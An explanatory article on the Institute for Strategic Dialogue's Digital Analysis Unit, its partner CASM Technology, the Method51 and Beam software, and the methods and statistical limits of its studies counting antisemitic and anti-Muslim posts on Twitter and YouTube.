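# The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's Digital Analysis Unit and its computational research methods

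## The unit, CASM Technology and the origins of Beam, 2012 to 2022

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a London think tank that studies extremism, hate and disinformation and advises governments and technology companies on how to respond. Sasha Havlicek and George Weidenfeld founded it in 2006. It is a British charity with sister organisations in Germany and the United States. ISD says it has focused fully on these subjects since 2014.

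Much of this research involves sorting more social media posts than any team could read, and ISD's Digital Analysis Unit (DAU) decides how to sort them. According to its public page, *Digital Analysis Unit*, the unit selects tools and technical partners, trains other staff, and keeps research practice consistent across ISD's projects and national offices. It also supplies evidence for policy work, for instance on whether platforms enforce their own rules. Its methods include statistics, language processing, open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material, and ethnography, which here means watching online communities closely over time. In November 2025 the page listed five people, two of them at ISD Germany and two at ISD US.

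The unit's founding date is unclear, but it existed by 2020, when it appeared in a BBC documentary, according to a picture caption in ISD's *Research & Analysis*. Francesca Arcostanzo was its lead in December 2022 and its director by April 2024, a post she still held in November 2025. She has a doctorate in public opinion and political communication and once monitored online conversation for the European Central Bank.

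Her biography on the unit's page also lists her as a partner at CASM Technology, the company that builds and runs much of the analysis software used in ISD's research. She therefore has a tie to a supplier while directing the unit that selects ISD's technical partners. ISD discloses the tie but does not explain what "partner" involves or who decides when CASM Technology is a candidate for work. The tie does not show that the tools are poor, but it means that ISD's praise for them is not independent.

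### From Demos to CASM Technology

The software existed before ISD began using it. According to Big Data World's *Carl Miller*, a conference biography, Miller founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM) at Demos, another London think tank, in 2011, and the company CASM Technology in 2014. Safety Tech Innovation Network's *The U.S-Paris Tech Challenge*, an interview piece from about 2022, says the company was formed ten years earlier, around 2012, which fits the research centre better than the company.

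Demos ran the centre with computer scientists at the University of Sussex. Between April 2013 and September 2014, David Weir of Sussex and Jamie Bartlett of Demos led a project for the National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM). The project summary, NCRM's *Towards a social media science*, described existing methods as doing little more than counting things in convenience samples. Researchers collected tweets by searching for particular words, so they missed tweets that discussed the same topic in other words. Weir and Bartlett proposed a system that would find the terms that tend to accompany tweets on a topic, filter out irrelevant results and update the search as the conversation changed. They also promised an ethical framework based on public attitudes and possible harm to the people under study.

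Wibberley, Reffin and Weir presented an early version of the software in *Language technology for agile social media science* (2013). Method51 followed in 2014 under an open-source licence. By March 2015 the Sussex group was using Method52, which Hakner described in *General election* (2015) as the software used for a study of Twitter in 15 marginal constituencies. The group had already used Method52 to monitor online misogyny and to work out who had "won" the televised debates on Europe between Nick Clegg and Nigel Farage.

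CASM's founders explained their reasoning on a social research blog, NSMNSS (2016). They argued that subject experts had long understood social science and now needed to do it on a new kind of material, so the tools had to work for people who could not program. Cooper reported in *How politicians are learning from social media* that Demos later added a visual dashboard for politicians, made with the computing institute BCS.

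### How Method51 works

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as relevant or irrelevant. Most classifiers of the time needed thousands of hand-labelled examples, but Method51 let an analyst make one in minutes. It used a technique that Settles (2011) had built into DUALIST, a labelling tool described in *Closing the Loop*.

The analyst first collects posts. On Twitter this meant using the API (application programming interface), through which outside software can request a platform's data. The analyst then sets aside a random sample and labels it by hand as a "gold standard" for testing. During training, the screen shows unlabelled posts, which the analyst assigns to categories, alongside lists of single words, which the analyst can mark as typical of a category. In Settles's example, the task is to separate messages about baseball from those about hockey, and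 "inning" is an obvious word to mark for baseball.

A Naive Bayes model learns from both kinds of label. For each category it estimates how often each word occurs. Faced with a new post, it computes

P(category | post) ∝ P(category) × P(word 1 | category) × P(word 2 | category) × …

and chooses the category with the highest result. The model is "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently of each other, which is false of any real sentence. It is very fast, however, and often good enough. A marked word enters the sum as imaginary evidence. In Settles's version every word starts with one invented occurrence in each category, and marking "inning" as a baseball word adds another 50 on the baseball side.

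Next, the software builds a rough classifier from the marked words alone and uses it to guess the category of every unlabelled post. It then re-estimates all the word frequencies from the human labels and the guesses together, giving each guess a tenth of the weight of a human label. Settles stopped after one pass because more passes took longer and rarely improved accuracy.

How much this helped depended on the task. Settles ran a test with no labelled documents and ten marked words per category, picked by a program that knew the right answers. The pass over unlabelled text raised accuracy from 50.1 to 70.7 per cent on messages from 20 discussion groups, and from 90.5 to 96.9 per cent on baseball against hockey. Vocabulary reveals a text's subject much more readily than its opinion, and the gain was smaller for telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, from 67.7 to 72.0 per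 cent.

The software then suggests labelling the posts the model is least certain about, since those labels should improve it most, and the words that best separate the categories. The analyst labels them, retrains the model, checks its score on the gold standard and either continues or gives up. The process was designed to let analysts give up early, so they could try a different distinction before wasting a week on one the model could not learn.

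Finally, the analyst links classifiers in a chain, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. *Optimising Agile Social Media Analysis* (Kober and Weir, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a political scientist who builds five classifiers specifically to study reactions to one speech by David Cameron, then the British prime minister. A search for "Cameron" also brings in tweets about the actress Cameron Diaz, so the first classifier removes those. The second sorts the remaining tweets by whether they are about David Cameron's personality, tax policy or the referendum on the EU. The other three each judge the sentiment of the tweets on one of these topics.

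### Scores, and why each event needed its own classifier

Three measures recur in this work. Suppose that 100 posts in a set of 1,000 are antisemitic, and that a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really belong to the category, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of posts in the category that it flags, is 60/100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

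F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy would make this classifier look better than it is. It labels 94 per cent of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would get 90 per cent right.

Wibberley, Reffin and Weir (2014), in *Method51 for Mining Insight from Social Media Datasets*, reported lower scores than someone who took automated opinion-reading at face value would expect. Their largest case study followed attitudes to the eurozone crisis of 2013. They tracked six topics in English, French and German, for a total of 18 streams of tweets, and gave each stream the same three layers of classifier.

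| Layer | Task | F1 across streams |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the tweet about the topic? | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Attitude | Does it express an attitude? | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Sentiment | Which of three sentiments does it express? | 0.1 to 0.8 |

These figures are for a word-counting model from more than a decade ago and do not measure anything ISD uses today. They do show that the same design worked well on some streams and failed on others, and that the failures grew worse as the task depended more on what a text meant than on its subject.

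Part of the trouble was that only some streams needed a relevance filter. A search for "#euro" also picked up sports competitions, while tweets about José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, were nearly all on topic. A deeper problem was that attitudes surfaced in short bursts after events, which the team called "Twitcidents", and the meaning of the tweets depended on the event. When the British prime minister gave a speech sceptical of the EU, many users responded with enthusiasm. A general sentiment classifier would count those tweets as positive, even though they indicated negative attitudes to the EU.

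Wibberley and colleagues concluded that analysts should study each event separately and draw their categories from the data. Their second case, a search for people who wanted gift ideas for Father's Day, supported this. They expected advertising, general chat and requests for ideas, but a tenth of the tweets came from people who were sad or angry about absent or dead fathers and should not be sent advertisements. The team found this group by building a classifier to remove the most common kind of tweet, looking at what remained, and repeating the process. The classifier for the group reached an F1 score of 0.564, against 0.844 for advertising in the first layer. Requests for gift ideas, which made up 4 per cent of the data, scored 0.583. Hateful posts are usually a small minority too, so the weak scores on small categories suggested that later work could face the same difficulty.

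The third case covered reactions to the inquest into the death of Mark Duggan, a young black man whom London police had shot. The categories (claims of injustice, approval of the verdict, warnings of riots, neutral interest) were specific to this story. F1 scores ranged from 0.451 to 0.842.

The argument for bespoke classifiers is persuasive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wibberley and colleagues built the software and chose the cases as illustrations. They also did not run the most direct test, training a classifier on one event and scoring it on another.

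Working quickly also had drawbacks. Kober and Weir examined 24 Twitter datasets from real projects and pointed out that the labels came from a single analyst in short sessions, rarely numbered more than a few hundred, and contained a lot of noise. Errors also accumulate when classifiers are used in sequence. If each of three classifiers passes on 80 per cent of the posts it should, and their errors are unrelated, only about half of the relevant posts get through all three.

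Kober and Weir also found a flaw in the treatment of unlabelled posts. In one dataset, an analyst had labelled 320 tweets and left 867,637 unlabelled. Each predicted label had a tenth of the weight of a human one, so together the predictions counted for about 270 times as much as the analyst's labels. Scaling the predictions down to match the human labels, along with some other adjustments, raised F1 on that dataset from 0.451 to 0.589.

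### Beam

ISD and CASM Technology began their partnership in 2015. ISD (2022) quotes Arcostanzo recalling a time when researchers called the work "blog sentiment analysis" and cared more about polarisation around particular issues than about disinformation. Work on the architecture of Beam, their joint system, started in 2018, and they officially launched it on 14 November 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By then they had used it for years. The team told the Safety Tech Innovation Network that Beam produced regular reports during the 2020 US presidential election for more than 300 organisations concerned with electoral integrity.

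Infosecurity Magazine, drawing on a white paper by Arcostanzo, Miller and Melanie Smith of ISD, describes Beam as having two layers. The lower layer is Method52, by then a kit of around 100 components for collecting and analysing data. The upper layer consists of six programs: Beam Collect, Beam Messages, Beam Hate Speech, Beam Accounts, Beam Network and Communities, and Beam Window.

Beam first collects data from Facebook, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, YouTube, 4Chan, Discord, several smaller platforms, news outlets and standalone websites. ISD's *Insights No. 42*, the newsletter that announced Beam's website, explains that the system then converts everything to a single format. Tweets and Telegram messages have different fields and labels, so analysts could not otherwise run the same analysis on both. Classifiers of the kind that Method51 introduced then categorise the data. For hate speech,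 the University of Sussex's *Practice* describes pipelines that locate posts geographically, discard irrelevant ones and sort the rest by the target and nature of the hate. Analysts next look at how accounts behave and what is changing within communities. The results go out as dashboards, charts, regular reports or alerts.

Arcostanzo told an interviewer that the Beam team rarely tries to establish whether a given item is correct, and concentrates on how content spreads and how that relates to political belief. Ethnographic work alongside the software adds context that counts cannot provide.

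ISD and CASM Technology use Beam to investigate single campaigns closely and to monitor continuously. Continuous monitoring is hard to reconcile with the lesson of 2014, because a classifier that runs for months will be applied to events its makers never labelled. Its counts may then change for reasons unrelated to the amount of hate. The remedy is to keep relabelling and retesting, so readers of any long trend line from Beam need to know when the analysts last did so. The same question applies to ISD's later studies with bespoke hate speech classifiers, including those on the Israel-Hamas conflict.

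ISD routinely calls Beam "award-winning", referring to the U.S.-Paris Tech Challenge of 2021, a competition for technologies against disinformation and propaganda in Europe. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) organised it. DFRLab's *US Paris Tech Challenge* (2021) lists eight finalists, who demonstrated their products to judges drawn mostly from the American and British governments and NATO, with $250,000 to share among up to three winners. ISD and CASM Technology won alongside the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for risk, and the makers of a verification plugin for web browsers. The award recognised promise, as the announcement mentions demonstrations and funding but no test of how accurately any entrant's software classified posts.

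The partners' share was $83,000 of American public money, which they spent on completing Beam, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A British research council grant and the Open Society Foundation had earlier supported the Sussex work on Method51. The magazine names no funder for Beam's development between 2018 and the prize, and $83,000 would not have paid for several years of engineering.

ISD has made larger claims than these records can support. The version of ISD's *Digital Analysis Unit* online in April 2024 credited the unit with "the most advanced open source online data analytics" in its field, but did not compare them with anyone else's. By November 2025 ISD had dropped that sentence but still advertised "real-time insights" into extremist networks, delivered to thousands of law enforcement officials and public safety bodies. It gave no figures for how quickly the alerts arrive or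 how often they are right.

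## Counting hateful posts with combined classifiers, 2022 to 2023

Method51 let analysts build a classifier from scratch for each new subject. For hate speech, ISD and CASM Technology later combined classifiers that other researchers had published, each trained on different posts and with a different idea of what counts as hate. They ran every post through a set of these classifiers and trained one more model to turn the results into a single decision. This kind of combined classifier is called an ensemble.

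### The Twitter study of March 2023

Miller, Weir and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble to compare English-language tweets from before and after Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022, in *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition*. Miller (2023) explained the method for general readers in *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over*. The team gathered over a million tweets, posted between 1 June 2022 and 9 February 2023, that contained any of 119 words, phrases and slurs related to antisemitism. They ran the tweets through 22 published algorithms and used machine learning to find which combinations of outputs classified tweets correctly.

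The ensemble flagged 325,739 tweets from 146,516 accounts. The weekly average rose 106 per cent, from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it. Miller called the flagged tweets "plausibly antisemitic", meaning that at least one reasonable reading of each fell within the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) working definition of antisemitism.

Miller estimated that the ensemble decided correctly about 75 per cent of the time. Readers cannot work out from accuracy alone how many of the 325,739 flags were wrong. They would also need the precision, the share of flags that were correct, which Miller's article does not give.

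### Other explanations for the rise

Miller acknowledged that the data lacked tweets taken down before the team collected it in early December. This probably makes the rise look larger than it was, because a tweet from June could have been deleted at any time in the previous six months, while one from late November had been up for only about a week. Deletions are unlikely to account for the whole rise, since more than half of the antisemitic tweets from before the takeover would have had to disappear, and none from after it. If a quarter of the earlier tweets and none of the later ones had disappeared, the earlier average would have been about 8,270 a week and the rise 54 per cent.

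On 15 February the team tried to collect the flagged tweets again and found that 17,589 of them, or 8.5 per cent, were gone. ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) puts the losses at 12 per cent of the tweets from after the takeover and 6 per cent of those from before. ISD suggested that Twitter was now removing a larger proportion, though it noted that tweets become unavailable for several reasons. The tweets' ages may be a simpler explanation. The older tweets had already survived at least five weeks when the team first collected them, while some of the newer ones were only days old. If tweets tend to disappear soon after posting, the newer ones would disappear faster even without a change in enforcement. In that case the losses before December were also probably larger than 6 per cent, and the true rise smaller than 106 per cent.

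The other complication is that the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, posted antisemitic threats on 7 and 8 October 2022, almost three weeks before the takeover. In *Conversations About Jews on Twitter*, Jikeli and Soemer counted every tweet containing the word "Jews". The daily average was 23,508 from January to September and 55,862 from 1 October to 6 November. The daily count peaked after Ye's posts and again when Donald Trump complained that American Jews did not appreciate him enough, but not on the day of the takeover.

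Miller and colleagues counted antisemitic tweets rather than measuring their share of all tweets, so more talk about Jews could have raised their figure by itself. Two facts about Ye's remarks make this less of a problem. The first remarks fell in the "before" period, so they raised the baseline and made the later rise look smaller. He made some of the later ones after Musk had briefly reinstated his account, so his influence is not entirely separate from Musk's.

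Some evidence suggests that the antisemitic share of tweets about Jews also rose. Jikeli and Soemer labelled a random 100 tweets about Jews from 30 October and judged 18 antisemitic, compared with yearly averages of 7 to 11 per cent between 2019 and 2021. Seven of the 18 concerned Ye. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 27 per cent, and the researchers had picked a day with unusually heavy traffic.

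Outside estimates agree on the direction but not on the size:

- The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, found a 61 per cent increase in antisemitic tweets when it compared the two weeks after the takeover with the two weeks before, as Jikeli and Soemer report. Both fortnights came after Ye's first remarks, which makes this a fairer test of Musk's effect, though a short one.
- The Jerusalem Post reported a 136 per cent rise in toxic comments, threats and identity attacks in tweets about Jews. The researchers behind that figure believed that extremists had begun arriving on Twitter well before Ye's statements.
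- Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, studied hate speech in general, most of it racist, homophobic or transphobic slurs. The weekly volume was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase and stayed high until at least May 2023, while overall activity grew by 8 per cent. The increase began just before the purchase, and they could not attribute it to any policy.

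Twitter's press office answered questions about the study with an emoji of a pile of excrement, according to Lima's Washington Post report, *Antisemitic tweets soared on Twitter after Musk took over, study finds*. Musk had denied an earlier report of rising hate speech by posting a graph of falling "hate speech impressions", without the underlying data. Impressions are views, which could fall even as the number of hateful tweets rose, but the available evidence suggests that views did not fall. Antisemitic tweets received an average of 6.4 likes before the takeover and 6 after it, so with twice as many tweets, total likes would have nearly doubled. Hickey and colleagues found that weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent.

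There is therefore good evidence that antisemitic tweets increased, but weaker evidence that they doubled, and neither study isolates the cause. Miller thought changes in moderation "only partly to blame" and suggested that publicity about the takeover had attracted people whom Twitter had previously confronted over hate. The data modestly support this suggestion, as 3,855 of the accounts in the study joined Twitter in the ten days after the takeover, more than triple the earlier rate but under 3 per cent of the total.

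### The YouTube study of October 2023

On 31 October 2023, just over three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, ISD published a second count in *Rise in antisemitism on both mainstream and fringe social media platforms*. Rose, Comerford and Guhl (2023) adapted the Twitter method to YouTube comments, partly because X, formerly Twitter, now restricted researchers' access to data.

The team searched YouTube for videos about the conflict and collected 5,070,851 comments from 11,220 of them. A keyword filter reduced these to 45,375 English-language comments that might be relevant to antisemitism. Analysts labelled 1,970 of those by hand. They used 1,199 to train the final model and 300 to test it, which leaves 471 for training some of the models that fed into it.

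Each comment received 57 annotations. They came from 18 publicly available models, ten word lists, three models trained for this project and four models from earlier work on hate speech in Britain and antisemitism on Twitter, among other sources. The final layer, the XGBoost algorithm, turned the annotations into a decision about each comment.

XGBoost uses many small decision trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the annotations, such as whether a toxicity score exceeds 0.6 and whether the comment contains a term from a certain list of slurs. Each route through the tree ends in a number that raises or lowers the comment's score. The algorithm fits one tree to the labelled comments, finds where the score is still wrong, fits another tree to reduce those errors, and continues in this way. With t₁, t₂ and so on standing for the numbers from the successive trees, and leaving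 out a constant starting value, the result is

P(antisemitic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …))

and the model would typically flag a comment when this probability exceeds one half. The advantage over a simple vote is that trees can learn combinations. A high toxicity score might mean little alone and a great deal in a comment that also mentions Jews. But XGBoost receives only the annotations and never the comment itself, so it cannot recover an irony that all 57 of them missed.

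### From test scores to error rates

Rose and colleagues reported a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.77 for antisemitic comments, which give an F1 of 0.74. Their "overall F1 score" of 0.82 matches an average over both categories, weighted by size, and so includes the easier task of recognising comments that are not antisemitic.

The test set contained 102 antisemitic comments and 198 that were not antisemitic. The model's recall was 0.77, so it caught about 79 of the 102. Those 79 made up 72 per cent of the comments it flagged, so it flagged about 110 in total, about 31 of them wrongly. The false-positive rate was therefore about 31 in 198, or 15.4 per cent when calculated without rounding to whole comments. With so few test comments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 21 per cent.

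Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the true share of antisemitic comments in the data. If the base rate were 10 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag 77 of the 100 antisemitic comments in a sample of 1,000, along with 139 of the other 900. Only 77 of its 216 flags would be correct, a precision of about 36 per cent.

| True share antisemitic | Share flagged | Precision |
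|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17.9% | 17% |
| 10% | 21.6% | 36% |
| 20% | 27.7% | 56% |
| 34% (the test set) | 36.3% | 72% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 77% |

Low base rates are realistic for posts that merely mention Jews. Jikeli (2023) estimated in *Proof That Antisemitism Is Up on Twitter and Other Social Media Platforms* that roughly 6 to 20 per cent of English tweets about Jews were antisemitic, depending on the period. Soemer, Miehling and Jikeli (2026) found 312 antisemitic posts among 8,048 German tweets about Jews or Israel, or 4 per cent, in *Antisemitische Diskurse in deutschen Tweets vor dem 7. Oktober 2023*.

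ISD used a keyword filter to raise the base rate, and it seems to have worked. The model flagged 15,720 comments from after the attack, at least 35 per cent of the filtered set. Under the test set's error rates, the true share would be about 31 per cent, or some 14,200 comments, so the count would be only about a tenth too high. However, the model never processed the five million comments the filter removed, and the recall of 0.77 does not cover any antisemitic comments among them.

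These corrections are less certain because antisemitic comments made up 23 per cent of the training set but 34 per cent of the test set. A random split of the same labelled comments would very rarely produce such a gap, and Rose and colleagues do not explain it.

### Growth in number and growth in share

The main finding was that antisemitic comments rose by 4,963 per cent, to about 51 times as many, between the three days before the attack and the three days that began with it. ISD's percentages and its total of 15,720 imply that the model flagged only about 130 comments in the three days before the attack.

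Most of the 51-fold rise in antisemitic comments came from more people commenting on more videos about the conflict. Rose and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for the increase in the share of comments that were antisemitic, "242%" and "2.4 times". A 242 per cent increase would make the share 3.42 times as large. Perhaps someone computed a ratio of 2.42 and then wrote it as a percentage increase, but the published text does not show which figure is correct. Depending on the figure used, the total volume of comments must have grown roughly 15- to 21-fold.

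ISD's figures for fringe platforms show how much the choice of data matters. The team counted all posts on those platforms that contained antisemitic keywords, whatever their subject, and found a little over three times as many in the three days after the attack. On YouTube, it had looked only at videos about the conflict, which had suddenly become the world's main news story. Soemer and colleagues later correctly quoted the 50-fold figure for YouTube as a rise in absolute volume, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of how much more antisemitic the platform became.

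Classification errors affect growth as well as totals. If the error rates are constant, the model flags a share of

flagged share = 0.154 + 0.616 × true share

where 0.616 is the recall minus the false-positive rate. False flags put a floor of 15.4 per cent under the result, even if no comment is antisemitic. Whenever the true share is below about 40 per cent, the count is too high. But the same floor makes relative growth look too small. If the true share doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the flagged share goes from 21.6 to 27.7 per cent, a rise of only 29 per cent. On this reasoning ISD's count would be an overestimate and its growth in share an underestimate.

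The reasoning fails if the false-positive rate changes between the two periods. Suppose the true share stays at 10 per cent while the false-positive rate goes from 10 to 20 per cent. The flagged share then rises by more than half, from 16.7 to 25.7 per cent. This could easily happen after a shocking event, because people quote hateful remarks in order to condemn them. Jikeli warned that automated detectors often mistake such condemnation for hate. On 24 October 2022, Jikeli and Soemer found 1,047 tweets containing a common slur for Jews, and 1,034 of them were retweets of one Jewish woman's complaint about a user with an abusive name. More than half of their sample from 30 October condemned antisemitism in some way. The same problem applies to the Twitter study, because its "after" period began while users were posting these condemnations.

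ISD's figures suggest that the error rates may have changed. If ISD calculated its share from the filtered comments, and about 35 per cent of them were flagged after the attack, then the share before the attack was about 10 or 15 per cent, depending on which growth figure is right. The lower figure is below the floor of 15.4 per cent. Either the model made fewer false flags before the attack or ISD calculated the share from all five million comments; it does not say which total it used. Testing the model separately on comments from before and after 7 October would have resolved much of this.

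### The anti-Muslim study

ISD repeated the exercise for anti-Muslim hate in December. Rose and Amanullah (2023), in *A 43-fold increase in anti-Muslim YouTube comments following Hamas' October 7 attacks*, started with 9,560,938 comments from 13,639 videos. Language and keyword filters left 269,718. Analysts removed comments about sport after noticing that many were about a fighter named Islam Makhachev. They labelled 2,000 comments, had colleagues recheck a random sample without seeing the first labels, and trained an ensemble with 60 annotations. It flagged 115,985 comments.

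The number of anti-Muslim comments rose 43-fold between the four days before the attack and the four days after. Rose and Amanullah also reported an eightfold rise in these comments per video. That figure adjusts for the larger number of videos but not for more comments on each one, so it does not measure the change in the share of comments that were hateful. They gave only weighted averages for precision, recall and F1 (all 0.82), not separate scores for the hateful category.

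Their method improved on the October study in one respect, as analysts read 200 comments that the filter had discarded to see whether it was missing relevant terms. This sample was too small to rule out a large number of missed comments. Even if none of the 200 had been anti-Muslim, up to 1.5 per cent of the 5.5 million discarded English comments, or about 82,000, could have been.

### Defining antisemitism for coding

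Every score above measures agreement with ISD's coders, so the count also depends on what they accepted as antisemitic. The IHRA definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". That is too vague for labelling comments, so coders rely largely on the eleven examples attached to it. Some are uncontroversial, such as calling for the killing of Jews. The disputed examples are mainly about Israel. One is denying Jews the right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. Critics regard this as a threat to free speech, although the text exempts criticism of Israel similar to that made of other countries.

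The main alternative to the IHRA definition is the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which relies more on context. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) argues that the declaration is hard to apply automatically because many of its distinctions depend on a speaker's intent, which a post rarely reveals. The study therefore uses the IHRA definition, divided into 26 sub-categories with positive and negative examples. This is a practical reason for choosing the IHRA definition and does not show that it correctly separates antisemitic posts from others.

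Rose and colleagues handled the problem by coding cautiously. They did not count a comment as antisemitic merely because it accused Israel of apartheid, since a person can make that accusation against Israeli policy without believing that the state's existence is racist. They also did not automatically count "from the river to the sea", which some people understand as a call to destroy Israel and others as a call for a political solution. This lowers the total, and ISD acknowledged that it may have underestimated antisemitism.

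The Twitter study had used nearly the opposite rule, counting a post as antisemitic if it had at least one reasonable antisemitic reading. A post containing only the slogan could therefore count as antisemitic in the March study but not in the October one. The two totals measure different things, even though both studies cite the IHRA definition.

Cautious coding can affect measured growth as well. Becker, Blatter and Stanevich, in *Decoding antisemitism online*, also coded ambiguous remarks as not antisemitic. In over 11,000 YouTube comments from the days after 7 October, they found that people who had once used hints and codes now celebrated violence openly. Coders who exclude ambiguous remarks miss some of the hints but count the celebrations, so part of a measured rise may come from hostility becoming more explicit.

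### Comparison with large language models

Analysts can also use a large language model for this work, giving it the definition in plain words instead of first labelling thousands of posts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets that experts had labelled under the IHRA definition. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic tweets, using a majority vote over 30 runs. On an earlier version of the dataset it scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 that other researchers had obtained from GPT-3.5 after training it for the task.

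ISD's F1 of 0.74 is not directly comparable with 0.66, because 34 per cent of ISD's test set was antisemitic, against 17 per cent of the other. With unchanged error rates, ISD's ensemble would have an F1 of about 0.61 at 17 per cent. The two approaches therefore seem to perform similarly, though testing them on different texts from different platforms limits the comparison. Much stronger models have appeared since, so Patel and colleagues' scores are not a limit on what language models can do now.

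The models made familiar errors, flagging quotations, news reports and posts that merely contained offensive terms. They also flagged the name Kiké and a misspelling of "likes", both of which resemble a slur. Prompts worked better when they included instructions to check for sarcasm and assess whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it. Surprisingly, most models may have done better without the instruction to compare the post with the IHRA definition.

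The Jewish Council for Public Affairs' *A Home for Hate* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.85 for GPT-4o, which its researchers used on 1.1 million posts. This is higher than ISD's F1, but the two scores are comparable only if the base rates were similar. The report also calls this "85% accurate", which confuses F1 with accuracy.

ISD has since adopted language models itself. For its study *Antisemitism across the extremes*, which covered posts from August 2024 to January 2025, ISD and CASM Technology used classifiers built on these models to find over 150,000 antisemitic posts from more than 1,000 violent extremist accounts in the United States. ISD's detection tools are not readily available to other researchers, as *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* points out, so outsiders cannot easily test whether the new classifiers beat the old ensemble on a shared set of posts.

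## Mapping platforms, accounts and narratives, 2022 to 2024

By 2022 many extremists were moving from the large platforms to places where their posts were harder to collect. Classifiers can only count posts that have been collected, so ISD and CASM Technology began testing ways to follow them. The Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, funded the project.

*Researching the Evolving Online Ecosystem* (Guhl, Marsh and Tuck, 2022) sorts the obstacles to online research into three types. Technological barriers include encryption, blockchain, and audio and video content, which software cannot search as easily as text. Ethical and legal barriers arise when users expect privacy or a platform's terms forbid collection. Fragmentation means that researchers cannot search all the publicly viewable material at once, so they have to know where to look.

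They also compared three ways of collecting data. Systematic searching uses software to extract posts in bulk, ethnography often requires researchers to join the community they study, and crowdsourcing relies on users to report what they see. During India's 2019 elections, for example, WhatsApp users sent suspect messages to "tiplines".

| Method | Where it can work | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
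| Systematic searching | Twitter, Reddit, 4chan, public Facebook pages, public Telegram channels | Depends on what platforms release; may break their terms |
| Ethnography | Closed groups, small communities, audio and video | Slow; may require deception |
| Crowdsourcing and surveys | WhatsApp and other private chats | Uneven reporting; extremists are unlikely to help |

Software for the smaller platforms was scarce. The team examined 13 tools, and four gave systematic access to content. Only one of those four, the University of Amsterdam's 4cat, was free and public.

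The team decided which platforms to test by taking accounts and groups from earlier ISD projects and listing the other sites they linked to. This gave 35 platforms for French, 31 for German and 21 for English. Guhl and colleagues acknowledged that the accounts were mainly far-right or conspiracist and all came from platforms they could already read. A group that had moved to a closed app without posting a link to it would not show up.

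### Telegram, Discord and Odysee

In *Researching the Evolving Online Ecosystem*, a follow-up with the same main title as its predecessor, Tuck, Guhl and colleagues (2023) tried systematic searching and ethnography on three platforms but did not try crowdsourcing.

ISD researchers also looked for private Telegram groups, which do not appear in the app's search. They started with 253 public German-language channels, collected the messages from January to August 2022, extracted the links and checked by hand which were invitations. This turned up 80 private groups and six private channels, with between 8 and 12,049 members each. Some were effectively public. One invitation had appeared publicly 1,843 times and received over 35 million views.

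The researchers joined 28 groups and two channels, favouring the largest and those that looked most extreme, so their findings cannot show how common such material is in private groups generally. Members organised protests, passed on Russian state media and spread false claims that the government planned to use the army against protesters. The calls for violence against politicians shown in the report's illustrations come from a public group for former soldiers. The team joined one of that group's small private offshoots because of these calls. A bot there asked newcomers about their military service, but the researchers did not answer and were able to stay.

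They also downloaded one group's messages from nine months of 2022. The 76 most active of its 767 users wrote 78.7 per cent of the 22,165 messages, so a count of messages in such a group mostly reflects the habits of a few people. More than half of the users wrote three or fewer messages.

Discord consists of separate chat communities called servers. The team used keywords and the servers' recommendations of each other to find 31 servers in which Catholic extremist views were prominent and 16 in which Islamist extremist views were. Collecting messages with software would have required either a visible bot, which a server's administrators would have had to admit, or a bot posing as an ordinary user, which Discord's terms forbid. The terms also ban bulk collection, so the researchers read the messages manually.

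Most servers questioned newcomers. The team generally answered only if the questions did not ask for political or religious opinions. Of the 21 servers that met this condition, 20 let them in. Another eight asked nothing. By this count the team gained full access to at most about 28 of the 47 servers, although one passage in the report reads as if they had joined all 31 Catholic ones. They missed the servers with the most demanding ideological tests. In the others they found hatred of gay and transgender people, Jews and women in both communities, and support for terrorist organisations mainly in the Islamist one. Discord suspended one of the research accounts after two months, apparently because of the actions of other members of servers it had joined.

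Odysee, a video site built on a blockchain, was easier to collect data from than expected. CASM Technology connected Method52 to two Odysee interfaces, one for videos and payments and one for comments. From January 2020 to September 2022, the French channels under study posted 8,690 royalist, 6,035 neo-fascist and 4,084 Catholic fundamentalist videos. These labels describe the channels, as nobody classified all 18,809 videos. Together the channels earned less than $500 in Odysee's cryptocurrency, so money probably did not draw them to the site.

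Tuck and colleagues inferred from the upload dates that royalists had lost interest in Odysee by 2022. The dates are poor evidence for this, because a video imported from YouTube keeps its original YouTube date. About 41 per cent of the royalist videos contained a YouTube link that suggested an import.

Asking for consent would not have solved the ethical problem on Telegram or Discord, because members of an extremist group would probably refuse, leave or behave differently, and might threaten the researchers. The team decided not to pay extremists or pose as believers, which kept them out of the most secretive groups. They also noticed that researchers who break a platform's terms run less legal risk if they hide it, which gives them a reason to be vague about their methods when they publish.

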